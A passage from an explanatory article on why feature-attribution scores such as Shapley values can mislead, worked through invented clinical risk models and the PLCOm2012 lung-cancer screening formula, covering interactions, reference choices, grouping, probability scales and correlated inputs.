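They suggest a simple alternative, which is to decide what you want to know and then run the model on cases that show it. To find out whether the output rose or fell with an input, they made 20 copies of the record, varied that one entry across a range around its real value, and compared the outputs. They needed these runs anyway to get the correct answers for grading the attribution methods.

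For the example patient, these queries take only four runs of the model. One run without smoking history answers the question about the clerk's error, and one with smoking history alone answers the question about the young smoker. Two more runs, one without age and one without lung disease, complete the evidence that the estimate is high only when all three conditions are present. None of these results follows from the scores 12, 9 and 9. With ten inputs, ten runs are enough to remove each input in turn, although describing the model completely would take 1,024 runs.

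What-if queries show only how the model responds to the changes someone tries, and deleting one entry at a time has the same limitation as occlusion. In the model where any one condition adds 27 points, no single deletion takes the example patient's estimate below 29 percent. A doctor would have to try each condition on its own, or remove several together, to find out how much they matter. For a continuous input, testing 20 copies of a record cannot establish how the model behaves at values between those tested.

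### An irrelevant input with the largest score

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) make a separate criticism, based on logic, in *Explainability is NOT a Game*. They call a set of inputs sufficient if holding them at the patient's values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other inputs take. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any input were dropped, and irrelevant otherwise. Marques-Silva and Huang then look for cases in which Shapley values rank the inputs in a way that conflicts with this division.

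Their main example has four unnamed yes-or-no inputs. These could describe patients in a program that decides whom a nurse should telephone. The program selects patients who are not under specialist care and have exactly one of three symptoms. (Patients with two or more go straight to the clinic.) One patient is not under specialist care and has none of the three symptoms, so the program does not select her.

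The absence of all three symptoms guarantees this result, but the absence of only one or two does not. Whether she is under specialist care makes no difference, since no patient without symptoms gets a call. Yet specialist care has a Shapley value of 0.172, while each symptom has a value of −0.120, so ranking the inputs by absolute value puts specialist care first.

This happens because of the removal rule. Marques-Silva and Huang replace missing inputs by averaging over all 16 possible patients, of whom the program selects three. Knowing that a patient is not under specialist care doubles her chance of selection from 3/16 to 3/8, because all three selected patients are among the eight not under specialist care. The input gets credit for making a call more likely, even though the absence of symptoms then rules the call out.

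Marques-Silva and Huang reject the idea that the plus sign could warn the reader that specialist care pointed toward the opposite prediction, because that input plays no role in changing the prediction either. This patient would get a call only if a symptom changed.

In a check of all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no inputs, 99.67 percent of the functions had at least one case where an irrelevant input received a nonzero score, and 61.72 percent had at least one where an irrelevant input outranked a relevant one. The failure that matters most for a reported top factor, an irrelevant input with the largest score, is much rarer. It occurs in 1.9 percent of the functions, and in only 0.16 percent of all combinations of function and case. Trained models are not a random sample of these functions, so these percentages are poor guides to how often the failure would happen in a hospital.

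Such misleading scores also occur beyond tiny examples. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, prove that functions with these cases exist for any number of inputs above two or three. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) examines a published decision tree that classifies patients by nine facts, including neck stiffness, vomiting and seizures. An irrelevant input outranked a relevant one for 151 of the 768 possible patients, or about one in five. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) extends the examples to models whose output varies continuously, and includes cases in which the only relevant input scores zero.

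Shapley values can be defended on the grounds that they measure something different, which is how far each entry moves the expected output, on average, on the way from a typical patient to this one. By that standard, specialist care does matter. The score doesn't break the dummy axiom either, because specialist care changes the output for every patient with one symptom. Huang and Marques-Silva had expected the two notions of importance to be related, and they treat the lack of a relation as a defect in Shapley values.

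The reply seems right about the mathematics, and "refutation" is too strong a word for what they found. But it doesn't help someone who sees "top factor: not under specialist care" on the screen below the decision not to call. That person will take the factor as the reason for the decision, and the explanation is false if it is read that way.

Logical explanations can also distinguish the models that Shapley scores cannot. With high risk again defined as above 10 percent, the three-factor model's only minimal sufficient set for the example patient contains all three conditions. In the additive twin, each condition is sufficient by itself, because even age alone gives 11 percent. The rule would be "smoking *and* age *and* lung disease" for the three-factor model and "smoking *or* age *or* lung disease" for the twin. However, someone must choose the cut-off, and the rule does not show how far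 above it a patient's risk is. Marques-Silva and Huang also acknowledge that such explanations can take a lot of computation.

### Giving combinations their own scores

An explanation could avoid this problem by assigning the 27 points to the combination of inputs instead of dividing them among individual inputs. For the three-factor model, it would list 3 points for smoking history and 27 points for smoking history, age and lung disease together. Together with the reference risk of 2 percent, these two scores reproduce all eight rows of the table.

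A program can find the 27 without seeing the formula. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) gives the general rule, which is to run the model on every pattern of present and absent inputs in the group and combine the outputs with alternating signs. For three inputs, that means taking the patient with all three conditions, subtracting the patients with two, adding those with one and subtracting the one with none:

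32 − (5 + 5 + 2) + (5 + 2 + 2) − 2 = 27

The same sum for the additive twin is 32 − (23 + 23 + 20) + (14 + 11 + 11) − 2 = 0, so this single number distinguishes the two models.

Researchers have long recognised the need for such terms. According to *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026), individual Shapley values cannot reveal synergy or redundancy between inputs. *TT-FSI* (2026), which proposes a faster way to compute interactions, goes further and calls them invisible to standard SHAP analysis. Strictly, the three-factor model's scores include all 27 points, but a reader cannot recognise them.

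However, most reports of interactions stop at pairs. The Shapley interaction index for a pair is the effect the two inputs have together beyond their separate effects, averaged over the possible combinations of the other inputs. In the three-factor model, smoking history and age have no extra effect together when lung disease is absent and an extra effect of 27 points when it is present. The average is 13.5 points, and the other two pairs have the same value. Two conditions never raise the risk above 5 percent, but a reader who sees three equal pairs would reasonably infer that any two are enough to raise it substantially.

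SHAP interaction values can also misstate the effect of a single input. They divide each input's Shapley value into a main effect and a share of its pairwise interactions. Smoking history's share of its two interactions is 13.5 points, but its Shapley value is 12, so its main effect is −1.5. This would mean that smoking history by itself lowers the risk by 1.5 points, when it actually raises it by 3.

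The Shapley–Taylor index, which Sarpong and Commey describe as a generalisation of Shapley values to sets of inputs, divides the points differently. It keeps the effects of single inputs as they are and assigns the rest to the largest groups allowed. When groups are limited to pairs, smoking history alone gets the correct 3 points and each pair gets 9. The single scores are better, but the pair scores still hide the fact that all three conditions are needed. When triples are allowed, the index gives exactly 3 points to smoking history and 27 to the triple.

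A third option is the Faithful Shapley Interaction index. As *TT-FSI* explains, its scores define the best approximation of the model among formulas that use groups of inputs up to a given size, with errors weighted as in the regression that produces Shapley values. For the three-factor model, the best formula using pairs is off by 4.5 points for every patient except the two it has to match, compared with errors of 9 and 18 for the additive twin. The pair formula also predicts a risk of −2.5 percent for a patient whose only condition is age. "Faithful" here means as close as the permitted group size allows, and a reader who doesn't know that three inputs act together can't tell that pairs are too small.

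The sign of a pair's score can still show that the conditions substitute for each other. When any one of the three conditions is enough to add the 27 points, each pair scores −13.5 instead of +13.5.

### The number of possible combinations

Including the larger groups is difficult because their number grows quickly. With n inputs, 2ⁿ − 1 groups could each have a score, which means 7 groups for three inputs and 1,023 for ten. Only two scores are needed to describe the ten-input model, 3 points for smoking history and 27 for all ten inputs together, but nobody knows in advance which two. A report limited to pairs would instead list 45 pairs at 3 points each and give smoking history a main effect of −7.8.

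The scores also take a lot of computation. According to *TT-FSI*, the exact formula for the Faithful Shapley Interaction index needs the model's output for all 2ⁿ combinations of n inputs. The number of operations after that grows as n² · 2ⁿ for pairs and as 3ⁿ when every group size is allowed.

Several recent methods reduce this work by compressing the table of outputs. For example, two lists of 12 numbers are enough to rebuild a multiplication table with 144 entries. A tensor network does the same for tables with many dimensions, storing a large table as products of small ones. In the ten-input risk model, the output in each of the 1,024 rows is the sum of three products (the constant, the smoking term and the combination), so 60 stored numbers can reproduce the whole table.

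*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* uses such a structure to avoid visiting combinations one by one. Scoring a pair among ten inputs normally requires considering 256 combinations of the other eight. The method groups these by size into the nine coefficients of a polynomial, and the index is a weighted sum of those coefficients. The number of patterns still doubles with each input added to the group being scored. *Interaction Tensor SHAP* (2025) applies tensor networks to the Shapley–Taylor index. *TT-FSI* does the same for the Faithful Shapley Interaction index, using the fact that its complicated weights depend only on the number of inputs in a group. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* uses a different method for Shapley values that define removal through a causal model. Its algorithm finds a limited collection of input sets that determine all the others,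 and the interaction scores can be calculated from those as well.

This reduces the computation, but the doctor still has up to 1,023 numbers to read. A complete list of interactions is a good explanation only when nearly all the interactions are zero.

### Describing how an input acts

A shorter description might be enough if it showed whether an input works alone or depends on the rest of the record. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) proposes one based on direct queries. For each input, the program measures a standalone effect, by adding the input on its own to a comparison case, and an in-context effect, which is the input's occlusion score. Any difference between the two is due to interaction.

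With the reference patient as the comparison case, smoking history in the three-factor model has a standalone effect of 3 points and an in-context effect of 30, so Oh's rules label it "amplified". In the additive twin, both effects are 12 points and the label is "standalone". In the model where any one condition adds 27 points, the standalone effect is 30, the in-context effect is 3, and the label is "redundant". The three models therefore get different descriptions even though their Shapley scores are identical. With one comparison case, the method needs only 22 runs for a model with ten inputs.

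The rules have three more labels, for inputs that are inactive, reversed by the context, or gated, meaning switched off by another input. Interaction scores can miss the difference between gated and redundant inputs altogether. If a removed switch counts as on half the time, the interaction score is −0.25 both for the lamp that either of two switches can light, when both are on, and for a lamp that needs both switches, when only one is on. In the first lamp, each switch makes the other unnecessary, while in the second, the switch that is off blocks the one that is on. On test functions with known structure, Oh found that the sign and size of the interaction were never enough to separate these two cases, while the labels identified them correctly about three times in four.

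Oh tested six types of model on eight real datasets and found that between 45 and 57 percent of pairs of inputs with nearly identical SHAP values received different labels. In a model of medical insurance costs, smoking had a large effect on its own, but the part of its effect that came from interactions with other features changed sign at a body-mass index of 30. These interactions therefore add to the effect of smoking on one side of that threshold and subtract from it on the other, and a single score for smoking would hide this change.

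The labels depend on a threshold for how large an effect must be to count, which Oh leaves to the user. They also don't show which inputs interact with each other. Suppose one model requires smoking together with age, and lung disease together with a fourth condition, while another requires all four at once. Every input is labelled "amplified" in both models. Oh's program looks for interacting inputs in a second step, by scoring pairs among the 12 inputs with the strongest interactions, but this brings back the difficulty with triples. The labelling rules did about as well when applied to existing Shapley interaction values, so a hospital that already computes those values could add the labels to its reports without a new estimator.

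## A lung-cancer risk model whose top factor depends on how the question is put

The three-factor model was hard to explain because 27 of its points belonged to a combination of inputs. A model that only adds up separate effects should be easier to explain. PLCOm2012, one of the best-known formulas in cancer screening, is such a model on the log-odds scale. It estimates the probability that a current or former smoker will develop lung cancer within six years. Tammemägi, Katki and colleagues, who wanted a better way to choose people for screening, published it in *Selection Criteria for Lung-Cancer Screening* (2013). *Use and impact of risk-based eligibility models in low-dose computed tomography*, a systematic review by Mikl, Azizzadeh and colleagues (2026), found the model in 23 of 46 articles, about twice as many as the next most common model.

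Four of the model's eleven inputs describe smoking: whether the person still smokes, cigarettes per day, years of smoking, and years since quitting. The other seven are age, race or ethnic group, education, body-mass index, chronic lung disease, earlier cancer, and family history of lung cancer. Tammemägi, Church and colleagues later recommended screening people whose estimated risk is at least 1.51 percent (*Evaluation of the Lung Cancer Risks at Which to Screen*, 2014).

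The patient in this example is invented. She is 72 and white, had some training after high school, and has a body-mass index of 22. She has chronic lung disease and a family history of lung cancer but has never had cancer. She has smoked 20 cigarettes a day for 50 years and still does. The coefficients below are rounded from those in Merck Manuals' online calculator, *Lung Cancer Risk Estimation in Current and Past Smokers (6-year)*. The calculation counts a current smoker's years since quitting as zero.

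| Input | Term in the formula | Patient | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.0779 × (age − 62) | 72 | 0.779 |
| Years of smoking | 0.03173 × (years − 27) | 50 | 0.730 |
| Family history of lung cancer | 0.587 if yes | yes | 0.587 |
| Chronic lung disease | 0.355 if yes | yes | 0.355 |
| Years since quitting | −0.0309 × (years − 10) | 0 | 0.309 |
| Smokes now | 0.260 if yes | yes | 0.260 |
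| Cigarettes per day | −1.823 × (10/cigarettes − 0.4022) | 20 | −0.178 |
| Body-mass index | −0.0274 × (index − 27) | 22 | 0.137 |
| Education level (1 to 6) | −0.0813 × (level − 4) | 3 | 0.081 |
| Race or ethnic group | 0 if white | white | 0 |
| Earlier cancer | 0.459 if yes | no | 0 |

The contributions add up to 3.06. Adding the formula's constant of −4.53 puts her log-odds at −1.47, a risk of 18.6 percent. The constant alone gives 1.06 percent, the risk of a reference patient for whom every term in the table is zero.

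Her estimated risk of 18.6 percent is unusually high and may be too high. Tammemägi and colleagues built a related model that also covers people who never smoked, and it overestimated risks above 15 percent. The table still shows exactly how the formula produces her estimate.

The model is additive in log-odds, so occlusion, adding one input at a time, and Shapley values all give the numbers in the last column when they use this reference patient. This agreement between methods still doesn't settle which factor is the top one.

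### One smoking history, four inputs

Software that ranks each input separately would put age first (0.78), then years of smoking (0.73), then family history (0.59). But four rows of the table describe smoking, and together they contribute 1.12, well ahead of age. "Top factor: age" and "top factor: smoking history" are therefore both correct summaries of the same sum, and which one the doctor sees depends on whether someone set the software to group the smoking inputs.

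The developers could have combined the four smoking entries into one score before adding it to the rest. If that score contributed the same 1.12, smoking would also rank first in the ungrouped list, and nobody's estimate would change. A factor split across many inputs tends to rank lower because each input gets only part of the credit.

Grouping also helps with scores that look absurd on their own. The patient's 20 cigarettes per day *lower* her score by 0.18, since the reference patient smoked about 25. Nobody should read this as a sign that 20 cigarettes a day protect her. Inside the group, the negative score just reduces the total. (A program that ignored the signs when adding up the group would report 1.48 instead of 1.12.)

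But grouping can just as easily create an artificial top factor. Chronic lung disease and family history, combined as "medical history", contribute 0.94, more than age. All the non-smoking inputs together contribute 1.94, more than smoking. A grouping therefore needs a reason that does not depend on the result, and ideally the developers would choose it before anyone looks at the scores. Grouping the smoking inputs is reasonable because doctors think of a smoking history as one thing and because its entries constrain each other, so the same person can't be listed as both smoking now and having quit ten years ago. But one could use the second reason to group age with smoking duration too, since both rise by a year for every year a person keeps smoking.

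In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten people who build models and use explanation software. One of the needs that emerged was a way to combine related inputs and see their joint influence. In PLCOm2012, the inputs' scores can simply be added, as long as they are in log-odds. In a model with interactions, the program has to remove the whole group at once and recompute, because merging inputs can change all the inputs' Shapley values, as it did when age and lung disease became one input in the three-factor model.

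Age leads the list for good reason, and smoking should not be treated as the "real" top factor. Hüsing and Kaaks (2020), in *Risk prediction models versus simplified selection criteria to determine eligibility*, applied PLCOm2012 to German survey data and compared it with US screening criteria based on age and smoking alone, using a risk cut-off that selected the same number of people. People selected only by the model were 70.7 years old on average, and those selected only by the US criteria were 59.2, yet both groups had smoked roughly 40 pack-years (one pack-year is 20 cigarettes a day for a year). Lung disease was also more common in the first group, at 25 percent against 6, so age was not the only difference. Still, a doctor whose screen showed "smoking history" for all of these people would miss much of how the model's choices differ from those of the simpler rule.

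### The reference patient used to smoke

The terms in the table are zero for a 62-year-old who smoked about 25 cigarettes a day for 27 years and quit 10 years ago. *PLCOm2012 risk prediction model for lung cancer*, an R implementation of the formula, also codes a former smoker as 0 and a current smoker as 1. This reference person resembles the participants in the screening trial used to build the model. According to figures in ten Haaf, Jeon and colleagues (2017), *Risk prediction models for selection of lung cancer screening candidates*, current and former smokers in the trial who did not develop lung cancer had a median age of 62 and a median of 28 years of smoking, and about four in five had quit.

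So the score of 1.12 for smoking history compares the patient with another heavy smoker. Setting her four smoking entries to their reference values lowers her estimated risk from 18.6 to 7.0 percent. That 7.0 percent is the estimate for a woman with the same age, lung health and family history who smoked 25 cigarettes a day for 27 years, not for one who never smoked.

The formula cannot calculate her risk as a lifelong non-smoker, because zero cigarettes per day would mean dividing ten by zero. Merck Manuals also warns against using the calculator for people who have never smoked. A program can instead give the reference patient a lighter smoking record. If that patient smoked 10 cigarettes a day for 10 years and quit 30 years ago, with everything else as before, years of smoking contributes 1.27, years since quitting 0.93 and cigarettes per day 0.91, while age still contributes 0.78. Age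 drops from first place to fourth even with the smoking entries counted separately. Together, the four smoking entries contribute 3.37.

With that lighter record, the patient's own estimate would be 0.8 percent, which is below the screening threshold of 1.51 percent. At 7.0 percent, she would still be far above it. Whether she would qualify for a scan if it weren't for her smoking therefore depends on which comparison is used.

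A doctor who wants to talk about quitting needs another comparison, because a patient who quits has still smoked for 50 years. If the patient stopped today, the clerk would change only one entry, from current to former smoker, and the estimate would fall to 15.0 percent. After that, each year would add 0.078 to the log-odds for age and subtract 0.031 for time since quitting. The estimate would keep rising, but by a net 0.047 in log-odds a year instead of the 0.110 if she kept smoking.

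Kumarasamy, Betts and colleagues (2025), in *Future risk projection to engage ‘near-miss’ individuals in lung cancer screening eligibility*, used the formula in this way for 4,451 people whose risk was too low for screening. By age 80, 50.3 percent would reach the threshold if nobody changed their habits, compared with 44.1 percent if every current smoker quit after the first assessment. The gap is small partly because most of these people had already quit. These projections assume that the risk of people who quit will follow the pattern in the original trial data.

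In the three-factor model, changing only the reference can change the top factor. One possible reference is someone who, like the example patient, is older and has chronic lung disease, but who has no heavy smoking history. That person's risk is 2 percent, and smoking history gets all 30 points of the difference. Another is a heavy smoker with lung disease who is younger than the patient. That person's risk is 5 percent, and age gets all 27 points. Each reference differs from the patient in only one entry, so there is no dispute about how to divide the credit.

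Many programs average over a sample of reference patients. If half the sample were like the first of these two people and half like the second, the example patient's scores would be 15 for smoking history, 13.5 for age and 0 for lung disease. Lung disease scores 0 because everyone in the sample has it, even though deleting it from her record would lower the estimate from 32 to 5 percent. Similarly, smoking history will tend to score low if a clinic treats only heavy smokers and draws its reference patients from its own records. The low score correctly reflects how little smoking explains why her risk is higher than that of the clinic's other patients, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that her smoking doesn't matter.

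I would choose the reference based on the question. A doctor who suspects a mistake in the smoking entry should compare the patient's record with a copy in which only that entry is changed. If the doctor wants to know why this patient stands out, a typical patient from the same clinic is a better reference.

### The same contribution in percentage points

Few doctors think in log-odds, so the software may convert the scores to percentage points, which no longer simply add up. The table below groups the four smoking entries into one block and the other seven into another.

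| Smoking entries | Other entries | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| reference | reference | 1.1% |
| patient's | reference | 3.2% |
| reference | patient's | 7.0% |
| patient's | patient's | 18.6% |

The patient's smoking record adds 2.1 points to the reference patient's risk but 11.7 points to the risk of someone who shares her other entries. Those other entries alone add 5.9 points to the reference patient's risk, so the two blocks' separate effects sum to 8.0 points, but together they add 17.6. The extra 9.6 points arise because the curve that turns log-odds into probabilities is nearly flat at very low risks and gets steeper as the risk rises towards 50 percent.

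The model therefore has no interaction in log-odds but a large one in percentage points. Shapley values for the two blocks, calculated in percentage points, split the extra 9.6 points equally, which gives smoking 6.9. There are thus three defensible figures for how much smoking adds to her risk (2.1, 6.9 and 11.7 points), although its contribution to the log-odds in the formula is always 1.12.

One way around this is to report odds, the probability of the disease divided by the probability of no disease. Adding 1.12 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 3.1, so the statement "compared with the reference smoking record, hers triples the odds" is true whatever the patient's other entries are. It is less vivid than a statement in percentage points, and readers may confuse tripled odds with tripled risk. The two are close at a risk of 1 percent but not at 18.6 percent.

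The change of scale is less disruptive than the other choices in that it changes how much each factor seems to matter but, for a single patient, preserves the order of the effects of resetting entries one at a time. Probability always rises with log-odds, so the entry with the largest positive contribution in log-odds also produces the largest fall in probability when reset. Resetting age alone lowers the estimate to 9.5 percent, a larger drop than resetting any other single entry produces.

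The screening decision may have no meaningful top factor. The patient's age alone would raise the risk from the reference patient's 1.06 percent to 2.3 percent, her smoking record alone to 3.2 percent, and her family history alone to 1.9 percent. Any one of the three is enough to cross the 1.51 percent threshold, and resetting any one to the reference patient's value leaves her risk far above it.

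### When averages pick the top factor

Developers often want one top factor for the whole model. To find it, they usually average the absolute values of each input's scores across everyone in the training data, then rank the inputs by these averages. All ten developers interviewed by Okeson and colleagues used such rankings in their work, for example to check that a model relied on sensible inputs or to describe it to coworkers.

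An average score can describe very few of the patients it covers. Suppose we apply the three-factor model to 100 patients. Ten have all three conditions, and the other 90 are older people with chronic lung disease but no heavy smoking history. Measured against the original reference patient, each of the ten scores 12 for smoking history and 9 for each of the other two factors. The other 90 score zero on every factor because their risk is 2 percent, the same as the reference patient's. The averages are 1.2 for smoking history and 0.9 for each of the others. Smoking history is therefore "the model's top factor", although it ranks first for only ten patients and all three factors tie at zero for the rest.

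Okeson and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model trained on US census data to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital gain had the third-highest average score, 0.73, but was among the top three inputs for only 20 percent of people. Weekly working hours had a lower average, 0.43, but made the top three for 34 percent. A minority of people with very large scores pulled up capital gain's average. Capital loss moved even further, from eighth by average score to second by the gap between its highest and lowest scores.

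They then showed seven of the developers four such rankings side by side. The developers became less sure of what they had concluded from the usual one, as Okeson and colleagues had hoped. Some of the doubt was useful. One developer, following up on a ranking by how often an input reached the top three, noticed a group of patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, an implausibly low value that suggested missing or mistyped data. But the participants also worried about how long it would take to compare several rankings, and this small study looked at how developers reacted without testing whether they ended up with better models.

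The danger for the hospital is that someone approves the risk model because smoking history tops the overall ranking, as medical knowledge would suggest, and takes this as evidence about the next patient. The ranking doesn't justify that conclusion. It also depends on every earlier choice, including the grouping and the reference.

### Reading the formula instead

All the figures for PLCOm2012 so far came from a formula that fits on a few lines, and a reader can check them with a pocket calculator. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that high-stakes decisions should rest on models like this, which people can read directly, instead of on opaque models with explanations added afterwards. She reasons that if an explanation matched the model in every case, it would amount to the model itself, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that is simpler than the model must therefore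 be wrong in some cases, and the user usually can't tell which.

The three-factor model supports her, since 2 + 3S + 27·S·A·C is shorter than most explanations and includes the interaction that the scores don't show. Okeson and colleagues call such models "glass-box" models. Their examples are decision trees, point systems, and generalized additive models, which typically use a separate curve for each input and add the results.

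A readable formula also lets people see choices they may want to contest. The PLCOm2012 formula openly includes race, adding 0.39 to the log-odds for Black patients and subtracting 0.74 for Hispanic patients. Researchers have since produced a version without race, which appears in two of the articles in the review by Mikl and colleagues. With an opaque model, people would have to start from attribution scores and argue about whether to trust them.

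For lung cancer, the evidence doesn't show that readable models predict much worse than less readable ones. Mikl and colleagues describe a comparison of ten risk models in European cohorts with 240,137 participants, all with a history of smoking. Seven were conventional statistical models, including PLCOm2012, and three used machine learning. The models were similarly good at distinguishing people who would develop lung cancer from those who would not.

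This evidence is weaker than it sounds because two of the three machine-learning models use only three inputs, which leaves little for a flexible method to find. The comparison is most informative about the third, which uses at least 16. Readable models also differ in how well they predict. Ten Haaf and colleagues tested nine models, none of which used machine learning, on data from two large trials. They measured discrimination, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a person who develops the disease than to one who doesn't, where 50 percent is guessing. The results ran from 61 to 81 percent. PLCOm2012 was among the best three, with more than 77 percent in the trial that had supplied its training data and more than 68 percent in the other. Choosing carefully among simple models seems to matter at least as much here as choosing between simple and complex ones.

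Rudin's case has limits even where accuracy is not a problem. PLCOm2012 has a short, public formula, yet its top factor was still either age or smoking history, depending on how the factors were grouped and which reference was used. People who can read a model still have to choose which comparison to make, but if they disagree, they can find the reason in a few minutes.

Short formulas can also be harder to interpret than they look. Because the model divides ten by the number of cigarettes, going from 5 to 10 a day adds 1.82 to the log-odds, while going from 20 to 40 adds only 0.46. I doubt many doctors would see this at a glance. Raising the patient's body-mass index from 22 to 27 would lower her estimated risk from 18.6 to 16.7 percent, but that doesn't justify advising her to gain weight.

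The larger limit is that comparisons among models built on questionnaires and medical records can't show what a hospital would give up by insisting on a readable model for chest scans. Each of PLCOm2012's eleven inputs means something to a doctor on its own, but a program that reads scans takes in the brightness values of a huge number of points. Even a public, exact formula that listed a coefficient for each point would be useless to the doctor.

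## Correlated inputs and credit for an input the model never reads

A doctor can see which inputs PLCOm2012 contains by reading its formula, but not from attribution scores alone. Some versions of Shapley values can give the top score to an input that the model never reads. This happens because of the removal rule, and only when inputs are correlated, as heavy smoking and chronic lung disease are.

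Programs that fill in a removed input from other patients' records, instead of from a single reference patient, follow one of two main rules for choosing those patients:

- *The marginal rule*, also called interventional, draws the removed values from the whole population, whatever the remaining inputs are. If a program removes lung disease from a heavy smoker's record, it fills the gap from smokers and non-smokers alike.
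- *The conditional rule*, also called observational, draws them only from patients who match on the remaining inputs. Here the program fills the gap from other heavy smokers, who have lung disease more often.

If T is the set of inputs that the program keeps, the output v(T) in the Shapley formula becomes

marginal v(T) = average output when T has this patient's values and the rest come from a random patient

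conditional v(T) = average output among patients who have this patient's values for T

Sarpong and Commey note that the two rules agree only when the inputs are independent of each other, and that the choice between them is often the most consequential one in a Shapley calculation.

### A top factor that the model ignores

Suppose a hospital's model uses a lung-disease code (C) and a prescription for nicotine replacement (D):

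risk in percent = 2 + 15C + 15D

In this invented population, half of all patients have the code and half have the prescription, independently of each other. The record also contains an entry for heavy smoking history (S), which is present exactly when both of the others are, but the model never reads it. This gives four equally common kinds of patient, with risks of 2, 17, 17 and 32 percent. The average risk is 17 percent.

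The patient whose risk is being explained has all three entries and a risk of 32 percent, so the scores must add up to 15 points. The table shows the average output when the program keeps only some of her entries.

| Entries kept | Marginal rule | Conditional rule |
|---|---|---|
| none | 17 | 17 |
| smoking | 17 | 32 |
| lung disease | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| prescription | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| smoking, lung disease | 24.5 | 32 |
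| smoking, prescription | 24.5 | 32 |
| lung disease, prescription | 32 | 32 |
| all three | 32 | 32 |

The two rules give different averages whenever the program keeps the smoking entry and drops at least one of the other two. Under the conditional rule, keeping the smoking entry restricts the average to heavy smokers, who all have the code and the prescription, so the average is 32. Under the marginal rule, keeping the smoking entry doesn't change the average, because the entry doesn't affect how the other values are drawn and the model doesn't use it.

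With the same Shapley weights as in the three-factor model, the conditional scores are

smoking: 2/6 × 15 + 1/6 × 7.5 + 1/6 × 7.5 + 2/6 × 0 = 7.5

lung disease: 2/6 × 7.5 + 1/6 × 0 + 1/6 × 7.5 + 2/6 × 0 = 3.75

The prescription also scores 3.75, by the same calculation. Under the marginal rule, smoking adds nothing in any order, so it scores 0. Lung disease and the prescription each add 7.5 points in every order, so each scores 7.5.

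So with the conditional rule, the doctor sees "top factor: smoking history" even though the model doesn't use it. If she deletes the entry and reruns the model, the estimate stays at 32 percent.

Smoking's nonzero score doesn't break the dummy axiom, even though the model never reads smoking. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) explain why in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*. The axioms apply to the table of averages, and in the conditional column smoking changes the average from 17 to 32. Shapley's theorem doesn't cover whether the model itself depends on smoking.

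The effect also occurs with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten inputs, but the conditional rule also gave nonzero scores to the other seven. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in a model that predicts death within five years, built from US health-survey data on 25,535 people. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body-mass index. When they added body-mass index to the inputs being scored, the conditional rule gave it credit, and the scores of the other inputs became relatively smaller.

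### Patients who could not exist

The marginal rule avoids this error, but it has to run the model on impossible records. In the example, when the program keeps the smoking entry and draws the other two from the population, three quarters of the records it builds describe heavy smokers who lack the code, the prescription or both, and the population contains no such people.

This is harmless as long as the model ignores smoking, but another version of the model might use it. That version starts at 2 percent, adds 30 percentage points for a heavy smoking history, and adds 15 percentage points if the patient has exactly one of the other two entries.

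| Smoking | Lung disease | Prescription | Can exist? | Model that ignores smoking | Version that reads smoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | yes | 2% | 2% |
| no | yes | no | yes | 17% | 17% |
| no | no | yes | yes | 17% | 17% |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | 32% | 32% |
| yes | no | no | no | 2% | 32% |
| yes | yes | no | no | 17% | 47% |
| yes | no | yes | no | 17% | 47% |
| no | yes | yes | no | 32% | 2% |

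The two versions give the same estimate for every possible patient, so patient data cannot distinguish between them. Which one a hospital gets would depend on details of the training software. Yet the version that reads smoking has marginal scores of 22.5 for smoking and −3.75 for each of the other two inputs, compared with 0, 7.5 and 7.5 for the other version. The negative score suggests that lung disease lowers the estimate, although real patients with the lung disease code average 24.5 percent and those without it average 9.5 percent.

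Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) make this objection in general terms in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Marginal scores depend on the model's output for combinations of inputs that never occur in its training data. The model learns little about these combinations, so its output for them is a poor guide to what it learned about real cases. Their example is an input that is the product of two others, such as pack-years. Replacing pack-years without changing cigarettes per day or years of smoking almost always gives a record that contradicts itself. They also describe a way to exploit this weakness, which Slack and colleagues demonstrated. A dishonest developer can build a model that discriminates illegally on realistic records but behaves differently on the artificial ones Kernel SHAP creates, so the scores make it look fair.

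Some programs go further and draw each removed value separately, which also breaks the correlations among the removed inputs. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that this produces even less realistic records. The analysts in its study still rated this variant the clearest, which is evidence that its explanations are plausible but not that they are faithful.

Impossible records sometimes matter, because a clerk can create one by forgetting to enter a patient's smoking history. In the last row of the table, the model that ignores smoking still gives 32 percent, while the version that reads it gives 2 percent. A doctor who suspects a mistake in the record needs to know about this difference. The conditional rule can't show it to her, because it averages only over patients who exist and so gives both models the same scores.

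### The cost of matching patients

To apply the conditional rule, a program must estimate how the removed inputs vary among patients who match on the rest. As Kumar and colleagues point out, an exact calculation requires a separate distribution for every set of inputs. Ten inputs would require 1,024. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses models pretrained on tables of data to help with the estimation. *shapr* (2025) describes a software package for conditional Shapley values that offers several other estimators. But according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), the package doesn't provide confidence intervals with established guarantees for its conditional importance scores.

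Looking up matching patients can fail badly when each of a patient's measurements is unique in the hospital's data. Matching on any single input then leaves only that patient, so whichever input comes first in the order gets all the credit. Averaging over the orders gives every input the same score, including those the model ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi showed that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data made all ten scores equal. Programs can accept approximate matches instead, but the scores then depend on how close a match has to be.

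The conditional scores also depend on which facts someone chooses to list. If the hospital leaves smoking history out of the explanation, lung disease and the prescription score 7.5 each, the same as under the marginal rule. Listing smoking halves both scores, though the model and the patient are the same. Kumar and colleagues describe a two-input model to which someone adds an exact copy of one input. The model's predictions for real cases don't change, but the scores of both original inputs can. If the copied input is sensitive, two fairness audits of effectively the same model could reach different numbers.

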